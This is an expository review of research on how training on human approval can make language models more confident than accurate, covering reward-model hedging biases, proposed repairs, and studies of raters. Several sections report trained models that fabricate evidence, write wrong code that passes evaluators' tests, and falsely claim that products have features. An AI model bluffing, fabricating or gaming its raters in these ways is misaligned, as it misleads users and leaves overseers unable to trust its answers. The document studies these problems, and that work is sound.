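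Raters who can't check accuracy have reason to prefer unhedged answers if hedged ones are right less often, as they were in Zhou and colleagues' sample. But a policy trained on that preference can learn to drop its hedges without becoming more accurate, and the absence of hedges is then no longer evidence of accuracy.

A fair test would measure whether a reward model favors hedges on wrong answers over hedges on right ones. Researchers could take two copies of a batch of right and wrong answers, hedge only the wrong answers in the first, place the same number of hedges at random in the second, and compare the total scores. A good reward model would score the first copy higher. A general penalty for hedging would lower both totals about equally, so it wouldn't hide the difference.

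Fein and colleagues' results come close to such a test, and the models did poorly. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the top-ranked model scored the blunt version above the hedged one for about 99% of right answers and 98% of wrong ones. These figures count preferences and don't measure their strength, so the model may still have penalised hedges more heavily on right answers. But a mild and sensible penalty wouldn't make a model score a blunt wrong answer above a hedged right one.

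These tests used a rather weak form of uncertainty. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses self-doubt, and reward models might penalize a stated probability less, as Gaertig and Simmons's participants did. Leng and colleagues used numbers, but their low scores, 0 to 3 out of 10, imply that the answer is probably useless.

### Teaching reward models when confidence is deserved

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs, named after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training the policy. PPO-M changes the reward model. It uses pairs of answers that people have already compared and attaches a high and a low confidence to each answer. Further training then teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on the preferred answer and low confidence on the rejected one, by minimising

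−log σ(*R*(preferred, high) − *R*(preferred, low)) − log σ(*R*(rejected, low) − *R*(rejected, high)).

Here *R* is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. After this training, the Llama-3 reward model favoured high confidence on 64% of preferred answers and 38% of rejected ones, down from 97% and 94%. It still distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones about as well as before.

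PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores. It removes the statement of confidence, scores the bare answer, and compares that score, *r*, with a running average of recent scores, *m*. If the policy stated a confidence of *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1, its reward is

*r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5).

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 receives a reward of 2.8 if the policy stated 90% confidence, but only 1.2 if it stated 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 receives 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%. High confidence now raises the reward only when the answer is better than average.

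Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C needs an answer key, which makes them easy to apply, but as a result they match confidence to raters' approval rather than to truth. If raters preferred an assertive mistake, PPO-M trains the reward model to favor high confidence in it. PPO-C's bonus is also linear in the stated confidence *s*, so when a policy's expected reward is even slightly above average, it does best by claiming complete confidence. Proper scoring rules avoid this second problem, but they require knowing whether each answer was correct.

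Leng and colleagues trained two small language models with each method and tested them on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In these 24 comparisons with ordinary PPO, PPO-M reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in 23 and PPO-C in all 24, with little change in accuracy. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, one model's calibration error fell from 26 percentage points with ordinary PPO to 19 with PPO-M and 15 with PPO-C. On professional knowledge, the same model's error remained at 43 points with PPO-M and fell only to 38 with PPO-C.

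The repaired models often became less confident without much improvement in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On a standard measure of this, PPO-M did better than ordinary PPO in 13 comparisons and worse in 11, while PPO-C did better in 16 and worse in 8.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues' repair works inside the reward model and requires no retraining. Just before a reward model computes its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, called activations, which one can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers fed each model pairs of answers that differed only in whether they had a hedge. Subtracting the average activations of the blunt answers from those of the hedged ones gave them a direction, *p*, that roughly stands for hedging. For each new answer with activations *h*, they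 removed the part that lies along this direction, leaving

*h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*,

where *p* has length 1. The model then computes its score from what remains, so differences along that direction can no longer affect it.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the correct answer was hedged. A negative number means hedging raised the model's accuracy.

| Reward model | Before the repair | After the repair |
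|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The repair also made the preference for bluntness depend more on whether the reward model had ranked the right answer first. When Skywork-Llama-8B had done so on MMLU questions, it used to favour the blunt version of that answer almost always, and after the repair it did so 65% of the time. On questions it had got wrong, the figure fell from 99% to 34%.

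Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues tried the same method on labels of "low", "medium" and "high" confidence. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, it raised the correlation between the label the model favoured and the model's own accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which started out better calibrated, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, though removing only half of the component did no harm.

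The method failed to correct the models' tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favoured agreeing between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement often made the models ignore good suggestions too. In the worst case, on mathematics questions, the share of helpful corrections that AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted fell from 96% to 28%, and it accepted wrong suggestions more often than before. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models, a bias they consider too closely tied to content for such a simple repair.

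### When repairing one bias feeds another

Biases in a reward model are often correlated, so removing one can make another more important. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Once longer answers no longer raised the reward, training apparently pushed the model towards confidence as another way to score well.

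Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, because the shift appears only in the answers that a policy learns to write. They reviewed 30 published works on such repairs and found that none reported the evidence needed to rule out this shift. Fein and colleagues' repair for hedging may also shift the bias elsewhere, since they tested it on fixed sets of answers without using it to train a policy.

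Skywork-Llama-8B penalises hedging heavily, yet in this experiment's comparison runs, which had no length penalty, training on its unmodified scores left the policy's stated confidence where it had started. This is evidence that raters' preference for assertive answers doesn't always carry through the reward model to the policy. Only experiments on trained models can show how often a biased reward model produces a more confident policy.

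## Whether training on human approval makes models more misleading

Wen and colleagues trained a model on human approval and found that people then accepted many more of its wrong answers than before. This is the most direct way to test whether such training makes a model more misleading, but another team has since shown that part of the experiment depended on an unusual set-up.

### People judging answers before and after training

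For the reading task, Wen and colleagues cut each multiple-choice question down to the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. They started with Llama-2-7B, a small open model that had learned the task by imitating human answers, and trained it separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers on any subject. For programming, they trained a different small model to pass the two simplest tests, which stood in for student judges.

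Thirty-five people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the reading answers, and ten students judged the programs. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
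|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose each time, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate, in the last column, rose by 24.1 points on the reading task with the specialised reward model and by 18.3 points on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions it failed.

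Training lowered the detection rate *d* in the break-even rule for bluffing. On the reading task with the specialised reward model, *d* fell from 59% to 35%. If the penalty for a caught error is three times the reward for an accepted answer, answering was worthwhile before training only when the chance of being right was above 58%. After training, the threshold is 28%. The furniture maker's consultants could not change how vigilant she was, but training can change a model's answers so that their errors are harder to catch.

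Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The result also didn't come from a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes when judging the trained model's output.

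### How the trained models misled people

The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but evaluators often found the earlier inventions nonsensical or irrelevant and the later ones convincing. In an answer about open-access journals, the trained model invented economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also quoted real sentences that didn't support its answer. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, it defended one option throughout, and its reasoning errors became subtler.

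The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote, though the students' tests were not used in training. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one case, the evaluator rejected the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's full set of tests, but approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so students relied more on their tests, and it contained fewer of the mistakes they looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

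Most of these changes removed clues that an answer was wrong, and few made the answer sound more confident. The study is therefore evidence that training can make mistakes more convincing, but only indirect evidence that it makes models more assertive.

Wen and colleagues also trained both models on actual correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness now improved, and the false positive rate rose far less. On the reading task, evaluators often said they were unsure, because this reward had not improved the model's explanations. On the programming task, evaluators became better calibrated. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, and not training in general, taught the models to mislead.

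A final experiment tried to detect the problem with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier research, probes had picked out the flawed code of a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, scoring 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. On Wen and colleagues' programming model, a similar probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the sabotage model had learned to tell its good code from its bad code, while a model that has only learned what passes simple tests may not have learned this distinction.

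### A re-examination of the reading task

Three researchers who had planned to build on the reading experiment examined its code and found that neither the policy nor the reward model had enough information to answer the questions reliably. During training, the policy received only about the first tenth of a typical passage. The researchers gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it rated about 88% of the shortened ones as insufficient to settle the question. The reward model received none of the passage, only the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument. Wen and colleagues list these inputs in an appendix, but their main text doesn't discuss the missing passage.

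This left the policy little room to become more accurate. If it worked out the answers to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest, it would be right 56% of the time. It also couldn't abstain, because it had to choose an option and defend it. When the three researchers ran the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

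They then gave both models the whole passage. This meant replacing Llama 2, which can't process texts that long, with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer rather than after, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, and the original effect disappeared.

In another run, they kept the newer model and the new instructions but cut the text again. Accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return.

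The researchers re-ran only the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task, and nobody judged the new answers by hand. They didn't repeat the programming experiment, though they found problems in its code. About a third of the task descriptions were cut off, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that confused the students. Even so, the researchers said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

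Wen's team replied that the limited information was intentional, because raters in a hurry can't check a long article and a reward model that isn't given the article is a reasonable stand-in for them. They also said that other developers often shorten texts, and that nobody had instructed the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving.

The reply defends the reward model better than it defends the policy. Hiding the passage from the policy simulates a consultant who hasn't done the reading, not a hurried rater. Even the reward model had less information about the correct answer than the evaluators it stood for, who had three minutes with the passage. Their judgments were right nearly 60% of the time before the policy was trained, so they evidently learned something from the passage.

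### The evaluator's ignorance and the adviser's

With the same newer model and the same instructions, training in the re-examination raised accuracy to 72% with the full passage and left it near chance without it. But the researchers gave the passage back to the policy and the reward model at the same time. The passage can help the policy find the right answer and the reward model recognise it, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. An experiment to isolate the evaluator's distance from the truth would have to give the policy the full passage every time and vary only what the evaluator sees.

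The run with shortened passages counts against the simplest version of the thesis, that an evaluator who can't check answers always produces a bluffer. Either the newer model or the new instructions prevented the original pattern, but the researchers didn't test which. The new instructions described a system that marks each quotation as appearing in the passage or not. If those marks were present in this run, they gave the reward model some information about a text it couldn't read and made invented quotations less useful.

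It is also unclear how much this run rules out. Wen and colleagues mainly found that people approved more answers even though correctness stayed flat. A policy that remains at chance could still learn to argue more convincingly for its guesses, and detecting this would require a study with human evaluators.

### Shop assistants that aim to please

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Liang, Hu and colleagues, takes its term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to the truth. The researchers studied an AI shop assistant that sees a table of features for three products, while the customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature. They varied whether the table listed that feature as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product, and compared Llama-3-8B's replies before and after training for customer satisfaction.

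| What the assistant's table said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

An older model, Llama-2-7B, changed in much the same way. In one example, a customer wanted a microwave oven with a quick-start button. Before training, the model noted that the cheapest oven's entry didn't clearly list one. After training, it said all three ovens had the button and recommended the cheapest.

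The assistant is bluffing when it claims a feature that the table leaves unspecified, because it has no information about that feature. Claiming a feature that the table lists as absent is closer to lying, since this contradicts the table. Training greatly increased both, and the increase was somewhat larger for unspecified features.

The assistant might have misread the table, or it might have stopped reporting what it read. To find out which, Liang and colleagues asked the model itself whether the product had the feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is

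1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between these beliefs and what the assistant told the customer. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly, and also if they systematically reverse them, as a consistent liar's would. It is 1 if the two are unrelated. Training raised it by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model didn't become much more confused about the truth, but became less committed to reporting it. They acknowledge that such probabilities are a rough measure of what a model believes.

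They also had OpenAI's o3-mini look for four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. All four became more common. In the shop, paltering rose by 58% and unverified claims by 56%. Across 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, the increases were between 8% and 10%. Paltering also harmed customers more. On a scale where the best purchase scores 1 and a product without the required feature scores −1, it lowered the customer's result by 0.89, up from 0.49.

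These labels are less reliable than the counts of false claims. When 1,200 people judged a sample of 30 scenarios, they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. o3-mini matched the majority 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of the people agreed. In a second check, 300 people read o3-mini's reasoning and endorsed 89% to 96% of its verdicts, but the researchers admit that the reasoning probably swayed these people. Counting false claims about products takes less judgement. A language model still had to classify each reply, but the researchers could compare the result with the table.

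A bigger limitation is that the training used no human approval. The shop assistants come from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. Real customers who have met pushy salespeople might be more suspicious, and Lang and colleagues showed in their model of raters that suspicion can remove the advantage of hiding bad news.

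The earlier paper, however, comes close to varying only the evaluator's distance from the truth, since the assistant always had the table. When the simulated customer rated each conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's true benefit fell below zero, meaning the customer would have been better off buying nothing. When the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the conversation, satisfaction and true benefit rose together. At least for simulated customers, this is better evidence that distance causes the problem than anything in the dispute over the reading task.

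*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tests a more extreme reward, which depends only on how far a model shifts its listener's belief. Training more than doubled how far Qwen3-8B, a small open model, shifted a stubborn listener, from 0.37 to 0.86. In test cases called Old Bailey, after London's criminal court, models went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. They also fabricated more in conversations about houses and nutrition, which weren't part of their training. These results show how quickly fabrication can grow when the reward doesn't depend on the truth, but they are a poor guide to how much current assistants invent, because their developers don't reward persuasion alone.

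### Calibration after training

A more persuasive model isn't necessarily worse calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and that later training, including RLHF, harms their calibration even when it makes them more accurate. The paper also cites a finding that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from the format of a conversation rather than from raters' preferences.

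In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to damage Qwen3-8B's calibration by training it to be sycophantic, meaning to tell users what they want to hear. Agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the question earned 1 point, hedging earned 0.2, and contradicting the planted answer lost 1. Words that expressed certainty earned up to 0.5 more. To measure calibration, Sahoo then gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions and compared the probability it gave to its chosen option with how often it was right.

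Calibration didn't clearly get worse, despite the paper's title. The sycophantic model's calibration error was 10.3 percentage points, compared with 9.7 for the model without this training and 9.9 for a copy trained on correct answers to trivia questions. A gap as large as the 0.6 points between the first two would arise by chance about 38% of the time. Sahoo then applied a standard statistical correction to all three models and points out that the sycophantic model still had a larger error than the trivia model, 4.2 points against 3.7. But the model with neither kind of training had the largest error, at 6.0, so this is weak evidence of lasting harm from sycophancy.

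The null result has limits too. The margin of error is wide enough to hide an increase of a few points, and the training was short. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted mistake in two of the three replies that Sahoo sampled, so it may have needed stronger pressure to change. The test also measured the probabilities of options A to D, while part of the reward was for wording. A model could learn to write "definitely" without those probabilities changing. The shop assistants' claims likewise changed more than their measured beliefs did, and users see only the claims.

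Two other papers trace overconfidence to the mathematics of training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) examines direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, DPO minimises

−log σ(β log(*r*(preferred)/*r*(rejected))).

Here *r* is the trained model's probability of producing an answer divided by the starting model's, β is a positive constant, and σ is the logistic function. The loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, so if the data contain only one verdict on each pair, training can always reduce the loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, however slight the rater's preference was. This would produce overconfident probabilities even if every rater knew the truth.

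*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents evidence that GRPO, another common training method and the one Sahoo used, also harms calibration. GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper tests its remedy on two models built for mathematics, where final answers are usually easy to check, so their overconfidence can hardly come from raters who don't know the answer. A likelier explanation is that rewarding right answers gives a model no incentive to indicate which of its answers are uncertain. Kalai and colleagues make the same objection to most benchmarks.

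### How often current models guess

The models in these training experiments are small, and most are several years old. Outsiders usually can't compare the strongest current models before and after training, but they can measure how often the finished products guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for declining. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer.

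In autumn 2026, this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. In October, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in its article on the launch of Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

A model can answer more questions correctly than its competitors and still guess more. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score, 54, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Claude answered about 65% of all the questions correctly and 17% incorrectly, while Gemini answered about 59% correctly and only 5% incorrectly. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found a similar pattern in GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, 57%, but guessed more than its leading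 competitors.

A developer can also reduce guessing without giving up knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. (The firm removed questions that had become too easy in October, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones.)

Gemini 4 Carbon achieved the best score on the test and rarely gave a wrong answer instead of admitting doubt, so a capable model does not have to bluff often.

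The spread doesn't show why some models guess so much more than others, because the models also differ in their training data, their reward models, the benchmarks their developers watch, and how long they reason before answering. A low rate could come from raters who check facts, from a penalty for errors, or from a developer's decision to do well on this test.

The rate is also an imperfect measure of bluffing, because a mistake that a model was 90% sure about counts the same as a wild guess. Under this scoring rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so even a perfectly calibrated model that aimed for the highest score would get some answers wrong. The rates for different models also come from different sets of questions, because the more a model knows, the harder the questions it still fails. To find out how much of the guessing comes from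 raters' distance from the truth, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, changing only whether the raters could check the answers.

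## Judging AI work that exceeds the rater's expertise

The people who judged the reading answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment could have worked out the right answers themselves with unlimited time and the full passage. AI models now also do work that most of their raters couldn't do at all. Many researchers expect raters to reward confident bluffing more as the gap between the models' abilities and their own widens.

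### A prediction that can fail

If a model's tasks get harder while the people who rate its answers stay the same, the prediction is that raters will recognise a smaller share of its wrong answers, and that their approval will depend more on presentation, such as fluency and apparent confidence, and less on whether the answer is right. Training on that approval is then predicted to raise the model's confidence faster than its accuracy.

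All three could be false. Detection won't fall if the answers to harder tasks are still easy to check. Raters who lack the expertise might become suspicious or decline to judge instead of relying on presentation. Training could raise accuracy as fast as confidence if the most persuasive answers are usually correct.

Raters may accept fewer errors from a better model even if they catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a model is wrong 40% of the time and raters catch 60% of its errors, so they accept a mistake on 16% of questions. Its successor is wrong only 10% of the time, but raters catch just 20% of its errors, so they accept a mistake on 8% of questions. The incentive to bluff has still grown. If the penalty for a caught error is three times the reward for an accepted answer, the older model gains on average by answering only when it is at least 58% likely to be right, whereas the newer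 one gains however unlikely it is to be right.

### Where the idea came from

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) distinguishes between goals that are easy and hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods of persuasion and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce people's feeling of uncertainty than to increase their knowledge.

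Christiano thinks machine learning widens the gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies for whatever scores well. For a while, people can notice when a measure has gone wrong and replace it with a better one. Christiano expects this to eventually become too hard for human reasoning, and thinks there may be no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

This is a forecast about society as a whole, and the essay contains no data. The forecast also covers every kind of measurable goal, so confident answers are only one example. The three claims about raters are narrower and easier to test.

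Methods of helping people judge work beyond their expertise are hard to test, because if nobody can judge the work, the experimenters can't either. A design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using a model whose ability lies between those of two groups of people. The less able group judges the model's answers, with whatever help the researchers want to test, and the more able group checks those judgments. For example, people who can't code might judge programs, and software engineers would check their assessments. Researchers still have to extrapolate the results to work that no expert can judge.

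### Deferring to the model

In an influential sandwiching study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than either the model alone or people working alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the transcripts to find out why. On exam questions that tested knowledge, participants whose final answer was right had sent the model fewer messages on average than those whose answer was wrong (4.5 against 5.6), and those who sent none did best.

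Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. The transcripts don't prove this, since people may ask more about harder questions, but the strategy could produce the result without anyone assessing the model's reasoning. If a participant knows 40% of the answers and the model gets 70% right, with its mistakes spread evenly between the questions she knows and those she doesn't, together they score 40% + 0.6 × 70%, or 82%. She catches the model's mistakes only on questions she could have answered without it, so she catches 40% of them. On a harder test where she knows 5% of the answers, she catches 5%.

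In an experiment with 192 people and an early version of GPT-3.5, the model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who questioned it before answering were right only 69% of the time. Recchia and colleagues then tried a more realistic task. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a final estimate. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also got a list of questions GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer.

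Participants were right 74% of the time without the suggested questions and 73% with them. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by copying its answers. They may have overturned very few answers, or corrected some of the model's mistakes and rejected some of its right answers. For example, correcting a fifth of the mistakes and rejecting 8% of the right answers would also give 74%.

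The participants had some ability to tell good answers from bad, because their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose less when the answer was wrong. But their confidence still rose, even while they researched online, which was their best chance of finding the mistake. One participant, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

A search that finds nothing wrong justifies a small increase in confidence. Someone who begins 75% sure that an answer is right, and whose research would expose one mistake in five, should end up 79% sure. The search is weaker evidence if the person wouldn't recognise a mistake or doesn't know where to look. Specialists reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for questions it had got wrong, and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

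This is good evidence that non-experts can be poor at catching a model's errors even when they have time and an internet connection. It doesn't show that detection falls as questions get harder, because the experiment didn't compare levels of difficulty. Recchia and colleagues also point out that experts might do better, and that they tested only simple forms of help, not more elaborate ones such as having two models argue opposite sides.

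### Experts and planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked twelve people who had taught before to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI judge's scores and comments, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI judge's scores by at least two points. They discarded changes that nobody could have identified from the video alone, which left 26 errors.

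The experts disagreed with 44% of the AI judge's scores that were planted errors and with 10% of those that were about right. They noticed 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. They seldom revised their own scores, doing so for 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the scores that were about right.

The planted errors were in the AI judge's scores, and the videos were unchanged, so an expert who thought the AI judge was wrong and kept her own score was doing the right thing, not letting an error through. Only 17% of the revisions that followed a planted error moved towards the false score, or about 11 of 312 ratings. The experts had scored every video before they saw the AI judge's opinion, which may have protected them.

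All 12 experts missed a real mistake in a video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narrator said that DNA replicates during prophase I, but it replicates earlier, before meiosis begins. The experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge. The AI judge flagged the mistake.

Unlike the planted errors, this one could not be found without outside knowledge of the subject. That fits the claim that raters catch fewer errors when work exceeds their expertise, though the evidence is a single video. The case also shows that AI can bring evaluators closer to the truth by pointing out what they missed.

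### Fluent answers on unfamiliar subjects

People often can't judge the medical advice they receive. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people without medical training to rate answers to health questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform, and others came from a language model and had been graded for accuracy by physicians. Participants found the model's inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and often said they would follow the advice.

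Participants rated the model's accurate answers above the doctors' replies, so accuracy may have made some difference. The study shows that laypeople can find bad medical advice convincing, but not how much of this was due to presentation, because the model's answers differed from the doctors' in many ways. It also didn't test whether presentation matters more as the subject becomes less familiar.

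*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing that. People evaluated answers from several language models in three rounds, with tasks of varying complexity. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written. They also confused correctness with qualities such as relevance and consistency, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had reported more factual errors in irrelevant texts.

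The trend matches the prediction, but the researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds. Evaluators might also have relied on surface cues because they were tired. A cleaner test would give the same evaluators easy and hard questions in random order, with fluent and clumsy versions of each answer.

None of these studies trained a model on the ratings it collected. Wen and colleagues did, but they didn't vary how far the work exceeded the raters' expertise. The claim that training raises confidence faster than accuracy *as this gap grows* is therefore still an extrapolation.

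### Which research ideas are good

Even experts may have to wait years to find out whether a research idea was worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could judge AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. If AI systems take over much of this research, someone or something will have to decide which of their ideas deserve time and money.

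Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, the preferences they were strongly confident in matched those of people outside the discussion 68% of the time. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred answer in these pairs 77% of the time.

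The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did not clearly beat chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test is a poor guide to which model is best.

The gap between 77% and 60% applies to pairs chosen because a researcher had a clear and confident preference. Across all the proposals, the researchers agreed so rarely that a model could hardly have predicted their choices. Because the answer key consists of opinions, the test can't show whether the researchers or the models are better at picking ideas that would work. It measures whether an AI judge could stand in for scarce experts, which matters for detection only if those experts are good judges.

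After discussion, these researchers' preferences matched those of outsiders 68% of the time when the researchers were strongly confident, but only 42% when their confidence was medium and 46% when it was weak. Their confidence may have been informative because they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it, though it predicted agreement rather than truth.

Baig and colleagues also used recordings of the discussions to classify the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily correct. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and only an experiment would settle these disagreements. Another 21% came from differences over how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success, which even an experiment might not settle.

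The models' poor scores don't necessarily mean they have poor judgement. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models did 17 percentage points better on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

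### Scoring research by what happens next

Other researchers have tried checking ideas against later events instead of expert opinion. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals based on scientific literature up to 2025, then compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. Publications are a more public standard than ten people's preferences, but they record what researchers chose to do, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued would count as a failure.

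*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores models and human experts by the results of the experiments they design, and the best model beat the experts. The test has eight open-ended problems from AI research. A model or a human expert designs an experiment, a separate AI system runs it and reports the results, and the designer uses them to plan the next one. Sherburn measures "experimental taste" by computing power, so a model that needs half as much as an expert to reach the same score has twice the taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, against a baseline of 1 set by the best expert attempt at each problem. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did.

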